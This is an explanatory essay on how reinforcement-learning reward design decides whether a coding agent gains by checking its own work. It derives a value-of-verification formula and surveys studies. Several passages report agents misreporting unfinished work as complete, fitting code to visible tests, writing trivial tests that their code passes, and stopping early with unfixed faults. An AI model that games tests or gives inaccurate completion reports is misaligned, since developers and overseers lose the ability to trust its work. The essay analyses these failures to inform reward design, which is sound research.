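# How reward design decides whether checking its own work pays for a reinforcement-learning agent

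## Rewards, checks and completion claims

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and an update makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more frequent. Developers use this method to train language models as agents, which write text but also run commands, open files and edit code, see the results, and continue until they stop and report. Before it stops, an agent can check its work, which takes effort and may reveal problems. Whether checking raises or lowers the agent's expected reward depends on how the training designer scores success, failure, an honest report of failure and a false claim of success.

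Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make the phone-number column optional in a customer table. The agent writes the change, applies it to a development copy of the database and edits the code it has found that uses the column. It can now test the change, for instance by adding a customer without a phone number and opening the pages that list customers. Or it can skip the test and either report the job done or report it unfinished and name the part it has not confirmed. The change may well be right, but an invoice page in a file the agent never opened might crash on any customer without a number.

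### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

The developer's request is the task, and a rollout is one complete attempt at it, from the first command to the final report. After the rollout, a grader, which may be a program or another model, assigns the reward. For the database job, the grader might run a set of tests on the altered program and give a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this arrangement with the older fine-tuning of language models on human preferences, where each episode was a single response to a single prompt. An agent acts many times and sees only part of its surroundings. It receives its reward when the task is complete, sometimes with smaller rewards for progress along the way.

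The update then adjusts the model's parameters. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which a fixed function judges whether a response is correct. Every token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) gets the same reward, and the update makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. A check gets no separate reward under this scheme. If the agent opened the invoice page, saw the crash and fixed it, the update makes that testing more likely when the whole job succeeds and less likely when the job fails anyway.

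Training also mostly changes how often a model does things it already does occasionally. When Zhu and colleagues trained two small models only by penalizing their wrong answers, accuracy in mathematics still improved, because probability moved from those answers to others that the models were already fairly likely to give. The experiment didn't involve agents or checks, but the mechanism suggests that an update can hardly reinforce testing in an agent whose rollouts never contain a test.

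A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task, the training program samples a group of rollouts from the current model (64 in DeepSeekMath's own training) and scores them. It then makes rollouts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, typically of similar size, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory and computation by doing without that model. However, in its usual form GRPO compares whole episodes and cannot assign credit within one, according to *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), so the test, the edit and the closing claim of success all become more or less likely together. A group in which every rollout solves the task, or none does, also provides no training signal, because the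 scores don't differ. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) works around this by updating only on groups with mixed results.

### Three activities under one name

Writers on agents use "verification" loosely. *VReAct* (2026), which proposes a design for agents with built-in verifying components, finds the word applied to self-critique, confidence estimates, answer reranking, formal proof and models that score reasoning steps. To judge whether checking increases an agent's reward, we need separate names for three activities.

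From here on, *check* means only what the agent itself does to find out whether its work is right, such as adding the customer without a phone number. The grader's tests run after the agent has finished and determine the reward. The user's inspection comes after that, when the developer reads the change, merges it, or hears from the accounts department that invoices have stopped.

A check in this sense can be informal. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined the test files that agents wrote while working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Statements that only print a value outnumbered assertions, which fail automatically when a condition does not hold. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per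 task. A printed value helps only if the agent reads it correctly. Even when a test fails, the agent can still report success. VReAct reserves the word "verification" for verdicts that a controlling program enforces, and most checks do not meet that standard.

An agent's own checks and the grader's often give different results. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They counted a command as a self-test if it ran the repository's tests after the agent changed something, and they scored the work separately with tests hidden from the agent. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where a self-test had passed. In the database example, the customer list may open correctly when the agent checks it, while the grader's tests also cover the invoice page.

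User inspection is the slowest of these activities and usually the most expensive. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) calls it strong verification, because it can establish trust, and contrasts it with weak verification, which is fast but noisy. The paper's weak category includes both a system's comparison of its own answers and proxy rewards, so it combines the agent's checks with the grader's. That may be harmless for a user, but the difference is large for an agent in training, because the grader's result sets its reward and the result of its own check does not, unless the designer includes it in the reward.

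*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work falls to users. The paper identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back, drawn from 20,574 logged sessions with coding agents. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by presenting a partial or unverified state as complete. Only 1,504 episodes reached a visible resolution. Of those, 91.49% needed an explicit correction from the developer, and agents corrected themselves unprompted in 2.99%. The episodes include only failures that a developer noticed and objected to, so these numbers don't give an overall rate of false reports.

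### What a check costs

A designer can penalize the agent for each step or token. Even without such a penalty, checking can lower the reward in several ways.

Checking uses up some of a rollout's limited steps. Yang and colleagues allowed their agents 250 steps in the smaller of two scaffolds, the programs that pass an agent's commands to the computer. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and test output takes up space the agent still needs for files and instructions. An agent that tests every page listing customers may reach a limit before it fixes the invoice page or writes the final report.

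Before the agent reaches the limit, a check takes time from other work. After its first passing self-test, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average in the smaller scaffold, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In 80–87% of runs in that scaffold, the agent then submitted exactly the work it already had. The commands after the first passing test made up 42% of the computing cost of runs in the smaller scaffold and 66% in the larger one. The reward does not include this cost. The extra steps reduce the agent's reward only if they displace work that would have raised its score, or if the training method discounts later rewards, in which case the delay reduces the reward slightly. GRPO often runs without a discount.

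Checking also risks spoiling correct work. Yang and colleagues compared the agent's work when its tests had passed with the work it finally submitted. Later changes repaired somewhat more than they broke for Qwen3.6-27B, but broke more than they repaired for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose share of solved tasks would have been 1.7 percentage points higher if it had stopped at the first passing test. This damage came from edits made after a successful test, so it is as much evidence against continuing to edit as against testing. A check can also cause damage directly if it rests on a mistaken idea of what the program should do, and Chen and colleagues warn that such incorrect expectations can redirect a repair. For example, an agent that wrongly expects "n/a" on the invoice will see its test fail and may "repair" a page that correctly left the space blank.

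They also varied the amount of test writing through the prompt. When told to write new test files, GPT-5.2 solved 359 of the 500 issues, the same number as without the instruction, but used 9.0% more input tokens and 19.8% more output tokens. The totals matched because 27 issues went from unsolved to solved and another 27 went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes are surely due to chance, since each condition ran once per issue. When told not to write new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49.0% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer issues, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used 32.9% fewer and solved 9 fewer. None of the differences in solved issues were statistically significant, but the ranges of uncertainty include a real loss. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment compares different amounts of checking and has no condition that rules it out.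 The results still make it hard to assume that an extra test uses no extra tokens or always helps.

### The value of verification

These drawbacks have to be weighed against the benefits of checking. The value of verification is the agent's expected reward if it checks its work, minus its expected reward if it does not. Both expected rewards are calculated from the point where the agent has changed the database but not yet written the report. Both account for everything the agent would do afterwards, including repairs, further damage and the wording of the report.

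Suppose that 70 of every 100 rollouts that report at once earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. If 76 of every 100 rollouts that check first earn a 1, the value of verification is +0.06, and checking raises the average reward. If the tests use up so many steps that only 66 do, the value is −0.04, and the agent earns more on average by reporting straight away. The sign depends on the agent, the task and the reward. Changing the reward for an unfinished job can flip it even if the agent's skill stays the same, and the payoff formula that follows from the definition shows when this happens.

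*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an agent that must act on a stored piece of information, verify it first, or abstain. If the agent would make the same choice whatever it found, verifying uses resources and brings no benefit. Likewise, in the database job, an agent that will report "done" whether or not the invoice page crashes, and will not try to fix the crash, gains nothing from opening the page.

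The developer might gain a good deal. A user cares about things that the reward may leave out, and *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) accounts for some of them by assigning a value to each verified completion, a loss to each false pass (wrong work that gets through), and a cost to running the agent. By this measure, a setup that completes slightly fewer tasks can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough false passes and the user gives them enough weight. Suppose the agent finds the invoice crash but cannot fix it. An honest report may save the developer a day of missing invoices, but the agent gains nothing from the discovery if its grader gives failing work a reward of 0 whatever the report contains.

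The two values can also differ in the other direction. Long runs cost users money and make them wait. If the reward penalizes neither, an agent may test for another hour to slightly raise its chance of passing, even when its user would have preferred the result immediately. So a positive value of verification means that checking raises the agent's expected reward, but the user may not want that much checking.

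### What pays, what training produces, what the designer wanted

Working out the sign shows which behaviour earns more under a given reward, which may not be the behaviour the designer wanted. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and completion-oriented responses because honest reporting and obedience to a developer's constraints are harder to measure. They studied usage logs rather than the training itself, so this is a conjecture, but it fits their finding that faulty code fell as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026 while inaccurate self-reporting grew.

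Training may also fail to produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) put agents in simple settings where gathering more information carries a penalty and the best choice depends on how uncertain the agent is. Agents that relied on prompting or on ordinary reinforcement learning did not choose optimally even there. Agents can also keep working out of habit. When Qwen3.6-27B first passed a self-test, Yang and colleagues asked it whether to submit. It answered yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although its work already passed the hidden tests in 61–72% of the cases where it carried on.

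*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies reward schemes that give one amount for the verdict "this program is correct", which the grader cannot confirm, and another for an input that exposes a bug, which it can. Two such schemes with the same expected reward at the start of training can produce an honest model in one case and a bluffing one in the other. This happens because the model's success at finding bugs changes during training, which changes which behaviour earns more reward.

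## When a check raises expected reward

Suppose the agent that has made the phone-number column optional will report the job done unless a check changes its mind. Whether checking raises its expected reward depends on how often the work is already right, how good the check is, and what the reward pays in each situation that can follow. Seven symbols cover this:

- q is the chance that the work is right. Right work submitted as complete earns 1.
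- w is the expected payoff for submitting faulty work as complete. It is 0 if the grader catches every fault, higher if the grader misses some, and below 0 if the reward penalizes false completion claims.
- d is the chance that the check finds a fault that exists.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the check reports a fault in work that is right.
- B is the best payoff open to the agent once it has found a fault. It may attempt a repair, report the work as incomplete or submit it anyway.
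- B' is the payoff after acting on a false alarm, for instance by "repairing" an invoice page that worked.
- c is the cost of the check in units of reward. A c of 0.05 could mean, for instance, that the steps used up by checking lose 5 successes in every 100 rollouts.

### Deriving the formula

An agent that submits without checking earns 1 if the work is right and w if it is faulty, so its expected reward is

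q + (1 − q)·w

An agent that checks first can end up in four situations:

| Situation | Chance | Payoff before the cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Work right, check passes | q·(1 − f) | 1 |
| Work right, false alarm | q·f | B' |
| Work faulty, check finds the fault | (1 − q)·d | B |
| Work faulty, check misses the fault | (1 − q)·(1 − d) | w |

Its expected reward is the sum of each chance times its payoff, minus c. To get the value of verification, V, we subtract what the agent would have earned without checking. Whenever the check passes, the agent submits the same work that it would have submitted anyway, so those payoffs cancel. What remains is

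V = (1 − q)·d·(B − w) − q·f·(1 − B') − c

The agent gains B − w each time it finds a real fault, loses 1 − B' each time it acts on a false alarm, and loses c with every check.

Strictly, w in this formula is the reward for work that still contains the faults the check finds. A grader may miss most subtle faults and still catch any crash on the invoice page. For that crash w is 0, so finding it raises the agent's expected reward by more than the grader's overall miss rate suggests.

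### When the result changes nothing

If the agent will submit the work whatever the result of the check, then B equals w and B' equals 1. Both products are then zero, so V = −c.

Testing the work helps the agent predict which rollouts will earn the reward, but it doesn't change how many will. Suppose the work is right with probability q = 0.7, the test catches faulty work with probability d = 0.8, and there are no false alarms. After a failed test, the agent can be certain that the work is faulty. After a passed test, the chance that the work is right rises from 70% to about 92%. Tests fail in 24% of rollouts and pass in 76%, so the average chance across all rollouts is still 70%.

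*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* contains a general proof. Let b(z) be the agent's belief that the world is in state z, and L(a, z) the loss from taking action a in that state. The expected loss of the action is the sum of b(z)·L(a, z) over all states. A check returns some result o, and the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the possible results, the expected loss is then

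Σ b(z)·L(a, z)·Σ Pr(o | z) = Σ b(z)·L(a, z)

where the sum over o disappears because the chances of all results in a given state add up to 1. So a program that scored each check by how much it reduced the expected loss of an action already chosen, minus the cost, would never check anything. The proof assumes that checking leaves the world as it was, which a test that writes to the customer table may not do.

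Additional tests may come fairly close to this limit. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write new test files, it did so on 466 issues where it had previously written none, and the outcome stayed the same on about 90% of them.

### Six reward schemes

Now keep the agent and its check fixed and vary the reward. Let q be 0.7, d be 0.8, f be 0 and c be 0.05. The repair chance is ρ, and A is the payoff for a report of incomplete work. Assume that attempting a repair costs nothing extra and that the agent can tell whether it worked. After a successful repair the agent submits and earns 1. After a failed one it takes the better of A and w, so

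B = ρ + (1 − ρ)·(the larger of A and w)

With pass-fail rewards, A is 0 because work reported as incomplete earns nothing.

| Reward scheme | ρ | w | B | Expected reward without check | Expected reward with check | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail, good at repairs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.770 | +0.070 |
| Pass-fail, poor at repairs | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.674 | −0.026 |
| Pass-fail, grader misses 60% of faulty work | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.878 | −0.002 |
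| Credit of 0.3 for reporting incomplete work | 0.1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.700 | 0.739 | +0.039 |
| Penalty of 0.5 for a false claim, A = 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.644 | +0.094 |
| Same penalty, no way to report failure | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.550 | 0.536 | −0.014 |

The agent finds a fault in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of rollouts but loses 0.05 of reward for checking in every rollout. Checking therefore raises expected reward only if each fault found adds more than 0.05/0.24, or about 0.21, to the reward.

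Under a pass-fail reward, finding a fault helps only if the agent can repair it. An agent that repairs half the faults it finds gains an average of 0.5 per fault, well above the 0.21 needed for checking to raise its expected reward. An agent that repairs one in ten gains only 0.1 per fault, because the other nine still earn 0. Checking lowers this agent's expected reward, even though its check is just as accurate.

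The lenient grader also makes checking lower the expected reward, but for a different reason. The agent is again good at repairs, but faulty work now earns 0.6 on average without any repair. A successful repair therefore adds only 0.4, and since half the repairs succeed, each fault found adds 0.2 on average. Checking now changes the expected reward by −0.002, which is too close to zero to rely on, and a check that found 85% of faults would make the change slightly positive. Still, the grader's misses have eliminated a gain of 0.07 from checking and raised the agent's expected reward without checking from 0.7 to 0.88.

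Credit for honestly reporting a job as unfinished rewards the agent for finding faults it cannot repair. If the credit is 0.3 and the chance of repairing a fault, ρ, is 0.1, each fault found is worth an average of 0.37, with 0.27 from reports and 0.1 from repairs. An agent that doesn't check its work still earns more by claiming the job is finished (0.7) than by reporting it as unfinished (0.3). With a credit above 0.7, it would earn more by reporting every job as unfinished.

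A penalty for false claims also makes it useful to report a fault, because a false claim then earns less. An agent that finds a fault gets 0.1 on average instead of −0.5, a gain of 0.6. The penalty lowers expected reward with or without the check, but it lowers it more without the check, because an agent that never checks makes a false claim every time its work is faulty.

Most of that gain disappears if the agent has no way to report failure, for example because the rollout can end only with a submission that the grader treats as a claim of completion. The agent then receives the penalty after every failed repair, just as it would have without checking. Checking helps only in the one case in ten where the repair succeeds, which raises the reward by 1.5, from −0.5 to 1. Each fault found is therefore worth 0.15 on average, more than under the plain pass-fail reward but still less than 0.21.

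The assumption that the agent can recognize a successful repair matters only when reporting a fault is worthwhile. Without that ability, the agent with a credit of 0.3 would do best to report every fault it finds. V would stay positive but fall from +0.039 to +0.022 with that credit, and from +0.094 to +0.07 under the penalty.

The sign of V can also change while the reward stays the same. In the first row, V turns negative once the agent is right more than 87.5% of the time, because there are then too few faults to offset what the agent loses by checking. As an agent's first attempts improve during training, a check that used to raise expected reward may therefore start to lower it.

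### False alarms

The six cases assume a check that never raises a false alarm. If the check in the first row instead wrongly flagged 20% of correct work, and the agent's attempted repairs broke half of that flagged work, the loss would be 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07, which would cancel the whole gain.

The value of verification can fall below −c for an agent that acts on every alarm, but not for one that ignores alarms that are too likely to be false.

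*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* reports how often a lightweight check rejected faulty and correct results. After a simulated retail customer-service task, the model that had done the work reviewed at most the last eight messages, without database access, and accepted or rejected the result. It rejected 83 of 137 faulty results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). In a small airline test, it again rejected 61% of faulty results, but also 7 of 17 correct ones (41%). Rejections were final, so the model could not repair its work.

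Suppose an agent in training used the retail check and reported the work as incomplete after every rejection. Under a pass-fail reward with no credit for such reports, the agent would gain nothing from finding faults and would lose a success to false alarms in 7% of rollouts, so V would be about −0.07 − c. A penalty of 0.5 for false claims would raise V to about +0.11 − c, even though the check would be no more accurate.

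The paper's own calculation, in dollars, also shows that the review's value depends on the cost of an error. On tasks that alter customer records, the review was worth $0.96 per task if each false pass cost $2 and $96.75 if it cost $200. It added less than one cent to the cost of a task. These values exclude differences in task success that the review could not have caused. They also omit any loss from rejecting correct work, which is the second product in the formula. If each wrongly rejected result forfeited $20, the highest value that the paper assigns to a success, false alarms would take away about $1.40 per task, and the review would lose money overall if a false pass cost $2.

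### Proceed, check or decline

The formula applies to an agent that would claim completion if it didn't check. If the penalty for a false claim is large enough, the agent may earn more reward by declining the job from the start, which changes the calculation.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* gives the example of an agent that is about to use a shipping address it stored sixty days ago. The agent might reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before it ships something valuable. The evidence about the address is the same in both cases, but the loss from a wrong address is larger for the valuable item.

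The paper proves that as this loss rises, the best first move can change from proceeding, to verifying, to declining without verifying. For example, suppose the address has a 30% chance of being wrong. Declining reduces reward by 1, a check reduces it by 0.1, and the check gives the correct verdict 80% of the time whether the address is right or wrong. The agent should then ship at once if a wrong shipment reduces reward by less than 2, check first if the reduction is between 2 and about 8.7, and decline without checking if it is larger.

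At very low stakes, below about 1.6, even a failed check would leave shipping as the better choice, so the check has no use at all. Between 1.6 and 2 a failed check would stop the shipment, but this saves too little to cover the cost. The threshold of 2 follows from the formula for V with no repair. A fault found avoids a loss of 2 at the price of declining, a gain of 1, and a false alarm loses 1 by stopping a good shipment:

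0.3 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0

Above a loss of about 3.3, an agent that cannot check does better to decline. A check can then help only if the agent ships after a pass. But the address still has an almost 10% chance of being wrong after a pass, so the benefit of checking shrinks as the loss grows. Above about 10.3, the agent does better to decline whatever the check shows. There is no upper limit on the loss at which checking pays if the check is perfect and costs less than 0.7, which is the chance that the address is right times the cost of declining.

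A harsher penalty doesn't always lead to more checking. If the agent's check is unreliable and the agent can decline, a large enough penalty makes it decline without checking.

The paper tests a program called AMV-Guard, which sits between the model that proposes an action and the tool that carries it out. The program estimates how likely each remembered fact is to be wrong, runs the check with the largest expected gain, recalculates after the result, and then allows or blocks the action. One experiment changed only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the evidence fixed. The program checked in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. No harmful actions went ahead in high-loss cases, but they did in 64.2% of medium-loss cases, so a policy that weighs the loss from an error against the burden of checking can allow many errors by design.

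The main comparison tested AMV-Guard against a static policy in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. The environment could change after the agent had stored its memories. Both policies received the same estimates, costs and reliabilities, but the static policy did not revise its choice of checks after each result. The average cost of checking was 1.219 units with AMV-Guard, 33.9% lower than the static policy's 1.843. Among proposed actions that the program could fairly judge, both policies allowed every safe one and executed no harmful one. Task success was slightly higher with AMV-Guard, at 73.9% against 72.3%.

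In two other tests, checking still cost less, but measured task success was lower. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the underlying model, the cost of checking fell by 58.9% and task success fell from 74.8% to 70.2%. In AppWorld, a second simulated environment, a simplified version cut the cost by 21.3% and success went from 30.5% to 28.0%, with wide margins of error.

These results all come from tests of a decision gate, in which a program calculated for the model whether to check. No model was trained with these payoffs as its reward. The results support the arithmetic of when to check, but a model trained on such payoffs would have to learn the policy by itself.

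### Can agents weigh the price of a test?

*Calibrate-Then-Act* comes closer to that question because its agents choose whether to check, and some of them learn from a reward that includes a discount for checking. A correct final answer earns 1 multiplied by a factor below 1 for each check, and a wrong answer earns 0. The discount therefore lowers expected reward by more when the agent was likely to succeed anyway, whereas c in the formula above is a fixed amount.

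The simplest task has three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The agent can look into a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by the discount factor, or commit to a box. The best policy is to commit as soon as the probability that one box holds the prize exceeds the discount factor. In one example, the boxes had a 4%, 68% and 28% chance of holding the prize, and the discount factor was 0.2. Committing to the second box immediately would have earned 0.68 on average, while looking first could never earn more than 0.2. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the small model Qwen3-8B looked into the first box, then the second, found both empty and correctly chose the third, earning 0.04.

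With reasoning on but without the probabilities, the same model followed the best policy in 23% of 100 games. When the prompt stated the probabilities, this rose to 94%, and its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the 0.649 of a perfect player. The 23% partly reflects missing information, since nobody could play perfectly without knowing the probabilities. But the model also needed reasoning, because with the probabilities alone it followed the best policy in only 20% of games.

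In a second task, the agent answered factual questions and could look up a document first, but doing so discounted its reward by an amount that varied between questions. Always looking up a document raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but earned slightly less reward than never doing so (0.213 against 0.226). An agent that received a calibrated estimate of its chance of being right, and decided question by question whether to look up a document, earned 0.293. Checking can therefore be well worth it on some questions even when checking every question lowers average reward.

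The experiment with training used a file-reading task. The agent had to write code to load a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the columns. It could run a test that revealed one feature of the format, or run its code and see what happened. Both carried penalties, whose relative size varied, and file names gave hints about the format. These tests examine an assumption before the work is done, so they differ somewhat from checking finished work.

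Training with GRPO raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained agent always tested before first running the code, even when it could have learned what it needed by running the code at a smaller penalty. A second agent, trained on the same tasks, also received format probabilities from a small separate model. It adjusted its behaviour to the penalties and earned 0.268. This improvement over the first agent was modest, and was statistically significant only where the penalty for running code was no larger than the penalty for a test.

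Bad estimates can be worse than none. When the experimenters swapped the probabilities of right and wrong formats and made the wrong estimates confident, the reward fell to 0.203, below that of the agent trained without estimates. An agent that badly misjudges q will be wrong about whether a check raises expected reward, even when the designer has set the payoffs well.

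## Pass-fail rewards with visible, hidden and incomplete tests

Under a pass-fail reward, work that fails any of the grader's tests earns 0, and so does a report that the work is incomplete. If the grader never makes a mistake, an agent that finds a fault can gain only by repairing it. In the formula for the value of verification, w is then 0 and B equals the repair chance ρ. With no false alarms, this leaves

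V = (1 − q)·d·ρ − c

### Checking pays only through repair

Suppose the invoice page crashes when the agent opens it. If the page's code is in the same project, the agent can probably fix it and raise its reward from 0 to 1. If the page belongs to a billing service that the agent cannot edit, ρ is 0 and V is −c. Reporting the crash and abstaining both earn 0, so a guess never earns less than either.

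The more often an agent's first attempt is right, the better it must be at repairs for checking to raise the expected reward. Suppose a check finds 80% of faults and running it lowers the reward by 0.05. If the first attempt is right half the time, the agent must repair more than one in eight of the faults it finds. At 90%, it must repair more than five in eight. At 95%, checking every rollout lowers the expected reward even if the agent repairs every fault it finds.

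The reward also requires the work to pass every test, so ρ is the chance that no faults remain. An agent that has a 0.8 chance of repairing each of three independent faults will repair all three about 51% of the time. If it repairs only two, it earns nothing unless the designer gives partial credit.

If the agent never solves a task and the designer doesn't penalize steps, checking has no effect on the reward. Every rollout earns 0, so the agent has no success to lose by checking, and c is also 0. Such a group gives GRPO no learning signal. The pressure against checking comes from tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds on the first attempt but cannot repair a failed one.

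Some unsolved tasks are faulty. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, had a model judge whether coding tasks had clear instructions and tests that matched them. Faulty tasks were much more common among those that no rollout solved. An agent can carefully check its work against the instructions and still fail if they leave out something the tests require. When the team trained only on tasks that the judge accepted, the model did better on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third.

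### Visible and hidden tests

If the agent can run the grader's own tests, checking is easy. It doesn't have to write any tests, and it can predict its reward exactly from the results. But it can also read what the tests check. If a test adds a customer called "Test User" without a phone number, the agent could make the invoice page work for that name alone and get the same reward as for a proper repair.

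If the tests are hidden, the agent cannot fit its code to them as easily, but it has to write its own tests, which take more steps and predict the reward less well. The table compares three agents whose work is right 70% of the time before they check it. Checking with the grader's tests, when they are visible, finds every fault and lowers the reward by 0.01. Checking with the agent's own tests lowers the reward by 0.05, finds 60% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct work. Half of those false alarms lead the agent to break the work. A proper repair succeeds half the time, while fitting the code to visible tests succeeds 90% of the time.

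| What the agent does | V | Right results per 100 rollouts | Faulty results that pass, per 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the grader's tests and repairs faults | +0.14 | 84 | 0 |
| Runs the grader's tests and fits the code to them | +0.26 | 69 | 27 |
| Writes its own tests and repairs faults | +0.005 | 70.5 | 0 |

Fitting the code to the tests earns the most reward but produces the fewest correct results. Hiding the tests prevents the 27 false passes, but it also removes nearly all of the gain from checking. If the agent would have made proper repairs anyway, hiding the tests reduces the number of correct results it delivers from 84 to 70.5.

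The Qwen Team reviewed training rollouts of its model Qwen-Turbo and found that the agent fitted its work to visible tests in 30% of them. Those rollouts passed the grader 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts, so fitting to the tests was not associated with higher rewards there. The team had already closed several known leaks in its environments. The comparison also does not rule out that the agent fitted its work to the tests mostly on harder tasks.

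An agent can earn reward even more easily if it writes the tests that count towards that reward. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes an example from Google DeepMind's work on a method called MONA. The agent had to write a test and then code that passed it. It learned to test only that an empty list gives an empty list, and then to write a function that always returns an empty list. The code passed the agent's own test but did badly on held-out tests.

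Hidden tests only minimally improved the detection of cheating in *EvilGenie* (Gabor et al., 2025), which gave agents programming problems where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model that judged the work was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cases.

The agent's own tests can find slips, where the code doesn't do what the agent intended, but they rarely find misreadings, where the agent intended the wrong thing. If the agent wrongly believes that customers without a phone number should not appear in the list, its test will confirm that they don't. Suppose half of the agent's faults are misreadings, and its tests find 80% of slips but no misreadings. Then d is only 0.4. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, repairs half the faults it finds and loses 0.05 by checking, V falls from +0.07 to +0.01.

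### Stopping when the available tests pass

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark that combines public checks with mostly hidden tests. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, or steps, on one codebase, such as writing an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrading it version by version. The agent starts each step from the code it left after the previous one and has two to four hours to finish. Many steps come with public checks, such as sample programs and a script to run them. The grader runs its own tests, most of which the agent has not seen, and gives the step a 1 if the work passes all of them and a 0 otherwise. When the request is to make code faster, the output must stay correct and the speedup must exceed that of a reference solution.

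Nine models attempted every task four times. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of steps but completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts. Thirty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model.

Agents seldom failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the nine models, the median failed step ended with 77 to 93 minutes left. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents cited the time limit as a reason for stopping in only 3% of the reports, and 19% of failed steps ended without a report.

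These shares come from a sample of 2,157 steps, which Claude Opus 5.5 labelled without being shown which model had done the work or whether the work had passed. When it labelled 209 of the steps again, 94.5% of the new labels matched the original ones.

The agents' completion claims did little to help a user judge whether a step had succeeded. The grader failed 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete, compared with 65% of all steps. The failure rate for steps reported as complete ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7, but these two models' failure rates across all steps also differed widely (43% and 86%).

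Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one rollout, Claude Fable 5.1 was writing an engine that lays out web pages. Its engine passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, which are boxes that text flows around. Two public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden tests.

Runs that passed the same steps differed mainly in what the agents checked their work against. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent conformance suite in a successful run and fixed the bugs it exposed. In a failing run, Gemini 4 Argon tested only against one existing implementation. In a migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the program routed two web requests. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the program with the original version,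 noticed the difference and undid the change. An independent reference can expose a misreading, so it raises d where the agent's own tests are weakest.

Other agents found evidence of a fault and did nothing about it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation specified 0, but accepted the result because the previous version's code did the same. It stopped with more than three hours left without fixing the fault, so finding it could not raise the agent's reward.

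Most of these agents had more than an hour left, so running another test would rarely have turned a success into a timeout. Under the benchmark's pass-fail scoring, even a weak check would have raised their expected score, provided that they could repair some of the faults it found and did not act on too many false alarms. The time limit therefore does not explain why they stopped. They may have been too confident in their work, or their training may have favoured short runs. Zeng and colleagues studied finished models and did not vary the training rewards, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

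### Faults that the grader misses

Now let the grader miss some faults, and let m be its miss rate. Faulty work submitted as complete then earns m on average, so w equals m and

B = ρ + (1 − ρ)·m

B − w = ρ·(1 − m)

V = (1 − q)·d·ρ·(1 − m) − c

The gain from checking shrinks in proportion to the grader's miss rate, while the loss from checking stays the same. For the agent that is right 70% of the time, finds 80% of its faults, repairs half of those and loses 0.05 by checking, V is +0.07 with a perfect grader. V falls to 0 when the grader misses about 58% of faulty work.

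Individual faults can differ greatly from this average, because a fixed set of tests usually misses the same faults every time. Suppose the grader opens the customer list but never the invoice page. If the list crashes, repairing it raises the reward from 0 to 1. If only the invoice page crashes, the work already earns 1, and repairing the page adds nothing. The edit might even break the list, which would reduce the reward to 0.

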